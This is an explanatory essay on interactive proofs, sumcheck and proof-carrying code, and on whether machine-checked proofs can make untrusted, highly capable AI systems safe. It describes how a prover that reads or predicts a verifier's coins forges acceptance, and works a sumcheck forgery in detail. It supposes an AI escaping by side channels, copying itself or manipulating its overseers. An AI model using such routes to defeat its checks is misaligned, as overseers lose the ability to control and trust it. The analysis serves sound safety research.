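# Untrusted provers in complexity theory and proof-carrying code, and what they show about provable AI safety

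## How a trusted checker can use answers from a prover it does not trust

An untrusted prover is a person, company or machine that supplies an answer, with evidence for it, to someone who has no reason to take its word. Since the theory of interactive proofs appeared in 1985, computer scientists have found several ways for a weak but trusted checker to use such answers. These results now figure in a debate about how to use AI systems that are far more capable than the people overseeing them and may not share those people's aims. Some researchers propose accepting such a system's output only when it comes with a machine-checkable proof. How far the older results support this plan depends on what they guarantee and what they assume about the prover.

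### A factorisation that anyone can check

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted 130 digits on the social network X with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two large primes, from a list of numbers that the company RSA published as a factoring challenge. *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall) reports that factoring the slightly smaller RSA-250 in 2020 took a team several months and thousands of computers, and a member of that team expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much work. Checking Lu's digits takes one long division, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) printed both factors the same day, and any reader with suitable software can multiply them to check the result.

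Lu gave almost no account of his method, and claimed, perhaps as a joke, to have used paper and pencil. Hall reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but kjfriedo later credited graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents in a Slovak report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Checking the factors by division gives the same result whichever account is true. The record fell again on 19 September, when Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to factor RSA-896, which has 896 bits to RSA-260's 862. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing. Weis's (2026) announcement, *RSA-896*, contains little besides the number and its two factors, which are all a sceptic needs to check the result.

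Lu is the *prover*, the party that supplies an answer and evidence for it. Whoever does the division is the *verifier*, or checker, the trusted party that accepts or rejects the evidence. The 130 digits are a *certificate*, evidence that the prover sends once and the verifier can check without further exchange. Division proves that RSA-260 has a 130-digit divisor, but showing that the two factors are prime requires separate tests.

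A checking procedure should have two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. *Soundness* means that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with a stated small probability. A procedure can have one property without the other. Suppose a verifier multiplies only the last three digits of each proposed factor of RSA-260 and checks that the result ends in the same three digits as RSA-260. The real factors end in 581 and 379, whose product is 220,199, and RSA-260 ends in 199, so the real factors pass and the check is complete. It is not sound, because anyone can write down two other 130-digit numbers with those endings, and the check will accept them. Full division is sound. For example, RSA-260 has no divisors except 1, itself and two 130-digit primes, so the claim that it has a 50-digit divisor is false, and no prover can supply a 50-digit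 number that divides it evenly.

A more general example from logic is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes a formula such as (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) true. A person can try all eight choices for three letters, but n letters have 2ⁿ choices, and no known method runs in time polynomial in n on every formula. If a prover sends "x true, y false, z true", however, the verifier can check that answer one bracket at a time. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, call this the "obvious proof system" for the problem. NP is the class of problems whose true instances all have short certificates that a verifier can check quickly.

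### Why the prover's character drops out

Umans, in *Lecture 14*, a set of slides for a course on complexity theory, writes the two properties with quantifiers. Let L be the set of true claims, x a claim, w a purported proof and V the verifier's procedure:

- completeness: if x ∈ L, then there exists a w such that V accepts (x, w);
- soundness: if x ∉ L, then for every w, V rejects (x, w).

V must also finish in time polynomial in the length of x, so a verifier with limited computing power is enough.

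Completeness requires only one good string, but soundness must hold for all strings, and so for every possible prover. The string might come from a liar, be carefully chosen by a machine much cleverer than the verifier, or be typed at random. The verifier therefore needs no information about the prover's goals, workings or ability.

Other ways of guarding against a bad supplier depend on assumptions about how it might fail. In *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg review the options for a customer who rents computing power from a cloud company. The customer can run the same job on several machines and compare the results, which helps only if the machines do not all fail together. Spot checks on a sample of the answers catch errors if errors are fairly frequent. Trusted hardware can certify the result, provided that the hardware and the software beneath it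 work. With a sound proof system, the customer specifies correct behaviour and rejects everything else, without having to list the ways the supplier might go wrong.

The guarantee still covers every possible prover when the verifier can ask questions and toss coins. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) let any machine take the prover's place. If the claim is false and n symbols long, the verifier may accept it with probability at most 1/nᵏ, for each k and all sufficiently large n. This probability is taken only over the verifier's own coin tosses, and repeating the exchange many times lowers it further. They remark that the verifier need not trust or even know the machine at the other end, as long as it can trust the randomness of its own coins.

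A proof system's guarantee can depend on the prover's computing power. *Statistical soundness* holds even if that power is unlimited, but *computational soundness* holds only against provers too weak to break a stated cryptographic assumption. Cryptographers call a proof system with only computational soundness an *argument*, and many of the systems people have built are arguments. Anyone who wants to use an argument to check a very capable AI's answers must make an assumption about what that AI can compute, but not about its goals.

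Soundness is also one-sided. A verifier who rejects learns very little, since the claim may be false or the prover may have been unable or unwilling to prove it. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition doesn't require the prover to show that a false claim is false, or to reveal a true answer it knows.

The verifier does have to trust its own side. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For RSA-260, it includes the division program, the processor that runs it and the 260 digits, because a verifier that miscopies a digit will get a correct result about a different number. A verifier that tosses coins has to keep them unpredictable because, as Walfish and Blumberg point out, a prover who knows the questions in advance can arrange its answers to fool the verifier. For formal proofs, the trusted base also includes the axioms and the program that checks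 each step. A component counts as trusted because the guarantee depends on it, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it.

### Three traditions

Interactive proofs date from 1985, when two versions appeared independently. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted a wider notion of proof than NP. They saw NP as covering proofs that can be written down in a book, and wanted to include proofs that a lecturer explains to a class that can interrupt. In László Babai's version, as Babai and Moran (1988) describe it, the prover is Merlin and the verifier is an impatient King Arthur, who recognises Merlin's supernatural intellect but does not trust him. In both versions the prover may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier is limited to polynomial time and can flip coins. The theorems about interactive proofs concern which claims such a verifier can check.

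In outsourced computation, a verifier sends out a program and an input, gets back an output, and has to check the output with less effort than running the program would take. In 1991 Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy described a single reliable PC monitoring a group of supercomputers that run unreliable software on untested hardware. The natural certificate is a complete record of the computation, but reading it takes as much work as redoing the computation. The prover therefore has to encode the record so that a few random probes will expose a mistake. For years the known methods required far too much computation to be practical. Walfish and Blumberg say theorists began to reduce this overhead around 2007. Working prototypes followed within a few years.

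Proof-carrying code came out of operating-systems research at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) asked how the kernel, the privileged core of an operating system, could safely run a program from an unknown supplier. The kernel's designer publishes a *safety policy*, or specification, which formally states what counts as safe. The supplier sends machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The kernel acts as the verifier, checking the proof once and, if it is valid, running the code at full speed. Tampering in transit can go undetected only if the altered code still obeys the policy.

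Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research want to apply this last scheme to AI safety. Powerful AI systems would write programs with safety proofs attached, and hardware would not run any program without one. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) justifies this by soundness. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood, so people can check its proofs whether or not its aims match theirs. The AI may write the code and the proof but never the proof checker, which can be very small. The paper cites a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. This argument applies the earlier definition of soundness, with an AI in place of A′, and it is right as a claim about proofs as long as the trusted base is correct.

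### What the prover can touch

A′ can have unlimited computing power, but it can act only by writing on a tape. Goldwasser and colleagues define the prover and verifier as two machines that share an input and communicate through two tapes, with each machine writing on one and reading from the other. The prover computes, writes a string and goes inactive until its next turn. Babai and Moran's players likewise only print strings on a tape, which a fixed procedure then evaluates.

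The *message-only assumption* is that the prover can affect the verifier and the world only through the messages it sends. Nobody in 1985 needed to argue for it, because it was part of a definition. When someone applies the theorem to a physical machine, it becomes an assumption that may fail.

A *side channel* is any way of receiving information or having an effect that the model of a system leaves out. Timing is the standard example, and power use, shared memory and shared networks can be others. Designers leave such things out on purpose. Necula and Lee model a processor without its pipeline, cache, timing or interrupts. They argue that a complete model would be very complex and hard to trust, and that many of the details did not matter for the small programs they had in mind. The choice seems reasonable for those programs, but much less safe for an AI that spends days on a networked computer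 with access to tools.

A prover's messages may have effects that the theory does not allow for. The verifier in a theorem only runs its test on a message, but a person who reads the same message can be persuaded by it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that AI systems will be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They also say that the security of their scheme rests on the hardware that checks the proofs, and they want that hardware to detect tampering, so they do not suppose that a checked proof is enough by itself.

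When an untrusted prover hands over a proof, it helps to keep three questions apart.

Soundness lets the checker trust that an accepted claim is true, whatever the prover's motives, provided that the trusted base works and, for an argument, that the cryptographic assumption holds.

The object a verifier accepts, such as a number, a program or the design for a machine, can be dangerous even when the claim about it is true. A factor of RSA-260 would expose no messages, because RSA-260 is only a challenge number. A factor of an RSA key in actual use would be just as easy to check, but whoever held it could read the messages that the key protects. With proof-carrying code, the verifier learns only that a program obeys the safety policy. A program can obey a rule about which parts of memory it may touch and still leak a secret through the time it takes to run.

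Checking a prover's answer does not show what else the prover did while it ran. Weis published two factors that had taken 30 GPU-years to find. There is no reason to think the machines did anything else in those ten days, but if the software had also copied itself to another computer or gone through somebody's files, the factors would have been the same, and multiplying them would still have confirmed them. Hardly anyone worries about this with factoring software, but it may be the main worry when the prover is a capable AI. Working out what else such a prover could do requires facts about the machine, its connections and the people around it, which soundness allowed the verifier to do without.

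## What the theorems on interactive proofs guarantee

If a logical formula can be true, an assignment of truth values that makes it true is a short certificate of that fact. Nobody knows of a general kind of short certificate for the claim that no assignment makes a formula true. Interactive proofs let a verifier with limited computing power check such claims too, though with some chance of error, which can be made arbitrarily small.

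### The definition

Let V be the verifier, A the honest prover and A′ any machine that takes A's place. V tosses coins and must finish in time polynomial in the length of the claim x, while A and A′ may compute for as long as they like. A and V form an interactive proof for a set L of true claims if two conditions hold:

- completeness: for every x ∈ L, V accepts with probability at least 2/3 when it talks to A;
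- soundness: for every x ∉ L and every A′, V accepts with probability at most 1/3 when it talks to A′.

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) uses these thresholds. The exact numbers hardly matter, because V can repeat the exchange. If the honest prover always succeeds, V can reject as soon as one run fails. The bound of 1/3 holds for each run whatever the prover remembers of earlier ones, so the probability that V accepts a false claim in all of 81 runs is at most 3⁻⁸¹, which is less than 2⁻¹²⁸.

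In symbols, soundness requires a verifier V such that

∀x ∉ L ∀A′: Pr[V accepts x] ≤ 1/3,

where the probability is over V's coin tosses. The order of the parts matters. V comes before A′, so a single verifier has to work against every prover, including one built by somebody who has read V's program. If the order were "for every A′ there is a V", each prover would merely have some verifier suited to it, which is no help to a person who doesn't know what prover they are facing.

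The coins come last. A′ can react to whatever V sends, but its strategy cannot depend on coins that V has yet to toss.

"Every A′" includes provers that no computer could run. Lund and colleagues define a prover as any rule that assigns an answer to the questions so far, whether or not a machine could compute it. Babai's version is a game in which Arthur moves at random and Merlin plays optimally. Babai and Moran require Merlin's chance of winning to be above 2/3 if the claim is true and below 1/3 if it is false. Because Merlin plays optimally, any other player's chance of winning with a false claim is also below 1/3.

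### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points, six lines and two lines at every point, but they are not isomorphic, because the hexagon is in one piece. The difference can be much harder to find in larger graphs.

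A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling. To show that they are not, it would apparently have to rule out all n! relabellings, and for 100 points that is about 10¹⁵⁸. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, found a way round this with a short conversation. One round goes as follows:

1. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, G₀ or G₁. It relabels the points of that graph at random and sends the result, H, to the prover without revealing the coin.
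2. The prover replies with 0 or 1, naming the graph that H came from.
3. The verifier rejects if the answer does not match the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, as claimed, then H is isomorphic to exactly one of them. A prover with unlimited computing power can determine which one and answer correctly every time, so the protocol is complete.

Now suppose the claim is false, and G₀ and G₁ are both hexagons with different labels. Six points can be relabelled in 720 ways, but a hexagon has only 60 distinct labelled forms. Each form arises from exactly 12 relabellings of G₀ and exactly 12 of G₁, so the form the prover receives is equally likely to have come from either graph. The same is true of any two isomorphic graphs, so H carries no information about the coin, and the prover's answer is right with probability 1/2.

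A cheating prover passes all k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for twenty rounds. Goldreich and colleagues' version of the protocol puts all the relabelled graphs in a single message, which doesn't change the probability.

The graph protocol resembles a blind tasting, in which someone who claims to tell two drinks apart has to name the one in each unmarked glass. If both drinks are the same, a better palate doesn't help. Similarly, when the prover's claim is false, a cleverer prover is no more likely to convince the verifier, provided that the result of the coin toss stays secret.

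This protocol also needs the coin tosses to do more than ordinary certificates can. If a verifier tosses no coins, the prover can work out every question in advance and send the whole conversation as one message. Goldreich and colleagues point out that interactive proofs with such a verifier cover only NP, the class of claims with short certificates. Going beyond NP also requires some chance of error. Thaler (2023), in the book-length survey *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, explains that if no false claim could ever pass, the prover could again send a conversation the verifier would accept as one message, and the verifier could check it without tossing coins.

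### Checking a sum with too many terms

For several years graph non-isomorphism was one of only a few known examples. Lund and colleagues' method, now called the sumcheck protocol, disproved what they recall as the general belief among theorists that interactive proofs could handle little beyond NP. They first applied it to the permanent of a matrix, a sum with one term for each way of matching the rows to the columns. Thaler describes a more general form, in which the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial g in v variables over all 2ᵛ inputs made up of zeros and ones. The verifier has time to evaluate g at one point but not at all 2ᵛ.

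Thaler's example has three variables:

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

Its values at the eight inputs, from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, which add up to 12. A verifier could add eight numbers itself, but the same steps work for a hundred variables, where the sum has about 10³⁰ terms.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field F, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. For example, the whole numbers from 0 to 100 form a field if one replaces every result with its remainder on division by the prime 101. In F, as in school algebra, two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. The protocol relies on this fact.

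An honest prover who claims the sum 12 proceeds like this.

In round 1, the prover leaves x₁ as a variable X and adds up g over the four choices of x₂ and x₃. The four terms are 2X³, 2X³ + X, 2X³ and 2X³ + X + 1, so it sends 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier evaluates this polynomial at X = 0 and X = 1, gets 1 and 11, and checks that they add up to the claimed 12. It then draws a random number from the field, say 2, and sends it to the prover. The polynomial equals 69 at X = 2, so the prover now has to show that g(2, x₂, x₃) adds up to 69 over the four choices of x₂ and x₃, which reduces the sum to be checked from eight terms to four.

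In round 2, the prover leaves x₂ as the variable and sends 34 + X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 34 and 35, which add up to 69 as they should. The verifier draws 3, and 34 + 3 is 37, so the remaining claim is that g(2, 3, 0) and g(2, 3, 1) add up to 37.

**Round 3.** The prover sends 16 + 5X, whose values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 21, which add up to 37 as required. The verifier draws 6 and evaluates the polynomial there, getting 46. No variables remain, so the verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) itself. It gets 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 and accepts because the two values match.

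Suppose instead that a cheating prover claims the sum is 13. It cannot send the true polynomial 8X³ + 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so it must send a different one. The verifier also rejects any polynomial of too high a degree, and the highest power of x₁ in g is the cube. The prover's best plan is to choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at as many points as possible, which means three. One such choice is

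8X³ + 2X + 1 + (X − 1)(X − 5)(X − 20),

which equals 9X³ + 75X² + 26X + 2 in the field of 101 numbers. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 11, so it passes the check for 13. It agrees with the true polynomial only at 1, 5 and 20.

If the verifier happens to draw one of those three numbers, the prover has got away with it. The claim left over for round 2 is true, and the prover can be honest from then on. With any other draw, the leftover claim is false and the prover must send another false polynomial. The highest power of x₂ in g is the first, so the next polynomial must be a straight line, and two different lines agree at no more than one point. The same goes for x₃ in the last round. With the draws 2, 3 and 6, the two provers fare as follows:

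| Round | Honest prover sends | Prover claiming 13 sends | Verifier draws | Honest value there | False value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 9X³ + 75X² + 26X + 2 | 2 | 69 | 22 |
| 2 | 34 + X | 34 + 55X | 3 | 37 | 98 |
| 3 | 16 + 5X | 16 + 66X | 6 | 46 | 8 |

Each false polynomial passes the check at 0 and 1, but the error persists. At the end, the cheating prover is committed to g(2, 3, 6) = 8, and the verifier rejects because it calculates 46.

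The prover therefore has at most three lucky draws in the first round, one in the second and one in the third. A false claim survives only if at least one of them comes up, and the probability of that is at most

3/|F| + 1/|F| + 1/|F| = 5/|F|,

where |F| is the size of the field. Thaler's general bound multiplies the number of variables by the highest degree of any of them, which would give 9/|F| here. Counting each variable's own degree gives the tighter figure. With 101 numbers the bound is about 5 per cent. Thaler says that practical applications often use fields with between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ elements. At the lower end the bound for this example is about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁸.

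The verifier must draw each number after the prover has sent its polynomial. If the prover knew that the first draw would be 5, it could send the false polynomial above, answer correctly for the rest of the exchange, and the verifier would be certain to accept the sum 13. For this reason, the definition of soundness puts the verifier's random draws last.

If g has v variables, the exchange takes v rounds, and the verifier evaluates g only once, in the final check. Before then, it needs to know only the highest power of each variable in g.

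### From formulas to polynomials

The sumcheck protocol matters because many questions in logic can be translated into sums of polynomials over zeros and ones. This translation, called arithmetisation, represents true as 1 and false as 0. Then "not y" becomes 1 − y, "y and z" becomes yz, and "y or z" becomes y + z − yz. Each expression gives the right answer when y and z are 0 or 1, but it also has a value at other numbers, such as 6 or 50, and sumcheck uses those values for its random draws.

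The formula (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) becomes

(x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz)(1 − yz).

The product is 1 for every assignment that makes the formula true and 0 for every other. Its sum over all eight assignments is therefore the number of assignments that make the formula true. Here the sum is 2, because the formula is true when x and z are true and y is false, and when only y is true. A prover that claims a formula has no such assignment is claiming that the sum is 0, which sumcheck can test.

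For a formula whose n variables occur S times in total, Thaler shows that the verifier's work grows in proportion to S and that the verifier accepts a false count with probability at most S/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. The field should have more than 2ⁿ elements, or else the verifier learns only the remainder of the count. Numbers of that size have about n binary digits, so the verifier can still compute with them quickly.

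According to Mittmann's *IP = PSPACE* (2006), Lund and colleagues had the main idea on 13 December 1989, and Adi Shamir completed the theorem on 26 December by extending their method to PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, even if it needs exponential time. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes fast progress and fierce competition, with researchers sharing their results by e-mail.

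A typical PSPACE problem is whether a statement with alternating quantifiers is true, such as "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)". Many questions about games have this structure. For example, White can force a win in chess if White has a move such that, for every reply, White has another move, and so on. Arithmetising such a statement replaces "there is a y" with the "or" of the cases y = 0 and y = 1, and "for every x" with the product of the cases x = 0 and x = 1.

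In the example, the part after the quantifiers becomes (x + y − xy)(1 − xy). This equals x when y is 0 and 1 − x when y is 1. The "or" of those two cases is

x + (1 − x) − x(1 − x) = 1 − x + x².

This equals 1 at x = 0 and x = 1, so the product is 1 and the statement is true. However, the two cases each have degree 1 in x, and their combination has degree 2. Each quantifier can double the degree in this way, so after n quantifiers the prover might have to send a polynomial with about 2ⁿ terms, too many for a polynomial-time verifier to read.

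Lund and colleagues report that Shamir kept the degree low by adding dummy variables, and that Alexander Shen later found a simpler way. Only the values at 0 and 1 affect the truth of the statement, and at those points x² equals x. Shen's method therefore replaces x² with x wherever it appears, which turns 1 − x + x² into 1. Each replacement adds a round in which the verifier uses another random draw to check that the shorter polynomial matches the longer one at 0 and 1. The number of rounds and the length of every message stay polynomial.

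*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proves that the claims a verifier can check in polynomial time, using random coin flips and messages exchanged with a prover, are exactly those whose proofs a prover could generate in polynomial space. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs.

*IP = PSPACE* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) compares a clever opponent with one who mostly tosses coins. A player who can always beat the clever opponent has shown that the corresponding statement is true, and Shamir's theorem lets the coin-tossing opponent take the clever one's place. A verifier can therefore check a claim that one side has a winning strategy in a difficult game, even if it could never work out the best reply itself, as long as the rules are precise and the game is not too long.

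The other half of the equality sets an upper limit. A machine with polynomial memory could settle, without a prover, any claim that such a verifier can check. The possible conversations form a tree, with a branch for every message the prover might send and every way the verifier's coins might fall. Taking the maximum at the prover's moves and the average at the verifier's gives the best prover's chance of success. A computer can work through the tree one path at a time and reuse its memory, so it needs only polynomial space, though it may take exponential time.

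It follows that power beyond PSPACE is wasted on a single weak verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues credit Paul Feldman with showing that a prover confined to polynomial space can do everything in these proofs that an unlimited one can. Suppose a prover somehow knew which computer programs eventually halt, a problem that no computer can solve in general. It could not convince the verifier of every correct answer, because no interactive proof exists for that problem. (Two or more provers that cannot communicate can prove more than one can.)

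If a machine can decide whether a claim is true with a certain amount of memory, it can decide whether the claim is false with the same amount. So if a claim in PSPACE is true, it has an interactive proof, and if it is false, its negation has one. A sufficiently powerful and willing prover can therefore settle any such question for the verifier, whether the answer is yes or no. The definition of an interactive proof does not guarantee that the negation of a false claim has a proof, and nobody knows whether the negations of false claims in NP always have NP proofs.

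### Why a stronger prover gains nothing

The soundness of these protocols does not depend on any unproved assumption about what is hard to compute. For graph non-isomorphism it follows from counting relabellings, and for sumcheck from counting the roots of a polynomial. Neither count changes if the prover has a faster computer, a better algorithm or more time. If someone discovered a fast way to test whether two graphs are isomorphic, the verifier might no longer need a prover for that problem, but the protocol would be just as sound.

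An argument lacks this protection, because its verifier has to assume that the prover is not able enough to break the cryptography.

In an implementation, the guarantee can depend on the prover's ability if the verifier's coins aren't truly random. Computers often produce "random" numbers by running a formula on a short secret seed. If the prover is able to work out the seed from earlier draws, it can predict later ones, and in sumcheck a single correct prediction is enough to get a false sum accepted. The full guarantee therefore requires real randomness, such as from a physical source.

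The error probability also applies to each attempt separately. In the field of 101 numbers, a prover that submits a thousand false sums like the one above can expect nearly 50 of them to pass. An AI system might well make that many attempts in an afternoon. With 2¹²⁸ numbers in the field, the chance that even one of a trillion false claims passes is about 10⁻²⁶. Soundness covers every false claim, so the bound on the error probability holds however the prover chooses its claims.

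For the same reason, a designer should look for an explicit error bound. Goldwasser and colleagues' original definition applies only to "sufficiently large" inputs, so it guarantees nothing about an input of any particular length. The bounds 2⁻ᵏ and 5/|F| hold for the specific graphs or polynomial being checked.

### Formal claims and expensive proofs

The theorem has interested people who work on language models. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), notes on an MIT lecture by Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, summarizes it very informally by saying that PSPACE includes essentially "any problem you could ever dream of solving", so a weak verifier should be able to check a powerful model's answers. That is a fair summary for problems of bounded size that can be stated precisely. The question of what a student should say to a professor, an example from the notes, has neither a precise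 statement nor a provably right answer.

Arithmetisation starts from a formula or a program, so somebody has to supply one before the protocol can begin. The verifier then checks whether it has the property the prover claims. If the formula does not express what people meant, the answer is still reliable for the formula as written, but not for what they intended to check.

Replacing the missing formula with a human judge or some other black box does not work in general. Complexity theorists call such a box an *oracle*. It answers queries, but nobody can inspect how. Lund and colleagues note that Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle relative to which some claims that a formula has no satisfying assignment lack interactive proofs. The sumcheck protocol avoids this limitation by using the formula's structure. In the example above, the verifier had to finish by evaluating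 g at (2, 3, 6), which does not correspond to any set of true and false answers. A judge who can say whether a given plan is acceptable cannot answer when a yes-or-no feature of the plan has the value 6.

Even with a perfect formula, the honest prover may have more work than it can do. Counting the formula's satisfying assignments directly takes on the order of S² × 2ⁿ steps. With 100 letters, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for that factor alone. Completeness guarantees that a convincing prover exists mathematically but, as Gozon and Tian point out, gives no way to compute that prover's answers.

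Knowing the right answer may not help the prover much either. Suppose it has discovered, through some insight, that a formula has no satisfying assignment. To carry out sumcheck, it still has to supply polynomials with the correct values at points such as 6 and 50, and each of those values is a sum over an enormous number of terms. Writing out the insight as an ordinary formal proof might be easier, if a short one exists. For many computations that people want to outsource, researchers have since designed protocols in which the honest prover does little more work than the computation itself requires.

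Finally, the prover may decline to take part. In Goldwasser and colleagues' model either machine can end the exchange by sending nothing.

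## Where those theorems need the prover to be isolated

In the theory of interactive proofs, the mathematical definition of a prover includes the assumption that it can act only by sending messages.

### The prover as a function

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, a textbook draft, write an exchange as a sequence of messages m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on. If r stands for the verifier's coin tosses, the first four messages are

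- m₁ = V(x, r)
- m₂ = A′(x, m₁)
- m₃ = V(x, r, m₁, m₂)
- m₄ = A′(x, m₁, m₂, m₃)

and V computes its verdict from x, r and all the messages. The coins r are an input to V but never to A′. Soundness covers every function A′ of this form, but it does not cover a function that has r among its inputs.

The definition limits what the prover can affect as well as what information it has. A′ can influence the verdict only through m₂, m₄ and its later messages, and cannot alter x, r or V. A prover that could rewrite the verifier's program could make V accept any claim without a valid proof.

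The timing of messages could also carry information, as Babai, Fortnow and Lund point out in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. Their definition expressly excludes this, because it makes a prover a function of what is printed on its tapes. As a remedy, they suggest fixing the sender, recipient and time of every message in advance, using only the length of the input. Such a schedule does not change which claims have proofs, but somebody has to build a machine that follows it.

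### What a leaked coin does

In the graph protocol, a prover with a false claim can only guess the result of the verifier's secret coin flip, and it is right half the time. A prover that sees the result can send it back without looking at the graph it receives, so it passes every round with probability 1, however many rounds there are.

A partial leak does less damage. Suppose a side channel reveals the coin in 90 per cent of rounds, independently each time, and the prover guesses in the others. The prover then passes a single round with probability 0.95 and all twenty rounds with probability 0.36, compared with the theorem's bound of one in a million. Running 270 rounds would reduce the probability to one in a million again, but the verifier would need to know the size of the leak to choose that number.

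Sumcheck fails just as completely. In the earlier example, the true sum was 12, the honest first polynomial was 8X³ + 2X + 1, and a prover that claimed 13 lost when the verifier drew 2. Now suppose the prover knows beforehand that the first draw will be 2. It adds 67(X − 2) to the honest polynomial and sends

8X³ + 2X + 1 + 67(X − 2) = 8X³ + 69X + 69

in the field of 101 numbers. At X = 0 this equals 69. At X = 1 it equals 146, which leaves 45. The two values add up to 114, which leaves 13, so the polynomial passes the first check. At X = 2 the added term vanishes, and the value is 271, which leaves 69, exactly as for the honest polynomial. The claim left over for round 2 is therefore true. The prover sends the honest polynomials 34 + X and 16 + 5X, the final check compares 46 with 46, and the verifier accepts 13 with certainty.

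The same method works for any false sum. If the prover knows the first draw will be d, it can add c(X − d), which changes the claimed sum by c(1 − 2d), and choose c to get the sum it wants. The exception is d = 51, where 1 − 2d is 0 in this field, so the prover adds a multiple of X(X − 51) instead. A larger field gives no protection, because the bound 5/|F| holds only when the prover cannot foresee the draws. With 2¹²⁸ numbers in the field, the forgery takes the same few steps of arithmetic.

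### Secret coins and unpredictable coins

The graph protocol fails if the prover learns the result of the coin flip before it answers. Sumcheck is less demanding, because the verifier announces every draw and only has to make it after the prover has sent the polynomial. Theorists call the graph protocol a private-coin protocol and sumcheck a public-coin protocol.

In 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any private-coin proof can be converted into a public-coin proof with at most two extra messages. Arora and Barak explain the idea with graph non-isomorphism, which the prover can establish by showing that a certain set is large.

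Every labelled graph H that is isomorphic to G₀ or G₁ can be paired with each relabelling that leaves it unchanged. A hexagon has 60 labelled forms with 12 such relabellings each, which makes 720 pairs. Two triangles have 10 forms with 72 relabellings each, which also makes 720. The set of pairs therefore has 1,440 members if G₀ is a hexagon and G₁ is two triangles, but only 720 if both are hexagons.

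To test the set's size, the verifier picks a random function that assigns each pair to one of 4,096 slots, picks one slot at random, and sends both to the prover. The prover must reply with a pair in that slot and the relabelling that shows the pair belongs to the set. With 720 pairs, at most 720 slots are occupied, so the prover succeeds at most 18 per cent of the time. With 1,440 pairs, it can succeed at least 29 per cent of the time. After a thousand repetitions, the verifier can easily tell these rates apart.

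The verifier hides nothing here, so a prover gains no advantage by reading the verifier's memory as the coins fall. The protocol still needs randomness, and the prover must be unable to predict or control the coins when it fixes what they will test, which is each polynomial in sumcheck and the pair of graphs in this protocol. A prover that could choose the graphs after learning the function and the slot could search for an isomorphic pair that happens to pass, and one that could influence the choice of slot could steer it to an occupied one. Arora and Barak describe Merlin as having magic that reveals every coin Arthur has tossed but none that he has yet to toss.

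No theorem removes this second requirement, since a verifier whose coins follow a known rule can check only claims in NP.

Public coins therefore seem the better choice against a prover that might see inside the verifier, but they can make the honest prover's job harder. Finding a graph that falls in a given slot appears to take more work than deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic.

### Two provers in separate rooms

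For one kind of proof, theorists openly require the provers to be physically isolated. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) let two untrusted provers with unlimited computing power answer one verifier. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand and share a list of random numbers. Once the questions begin, neither may send the other a message or see the other's exchange with the verifier, and the verifier must enforce this. The paper compares the provers to two suspects who have rehearsed a joint alibi and then face questions in separate rooms. It also describes a bank customer with two cards and a cash machine that stops the cards from communicating.

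They wanted zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier of a claim without revealing anything else. The known general method with one prover relied on a cryptographic assumption, which adding a second prover made unnecessary. The first prover commits to a bit, 0 or 1, and the second reveals it later. Both know a random number s, which is 0, 1 or 2. The verifier flips a coin and sends the result, 0 or 1, to the first prover. The first prover adds s to the bit if the result is 0 and subtracts s from the bit if it is 1, then returns the remainder on division by 3. When the second prover sends s, the verifier can work out the bit.

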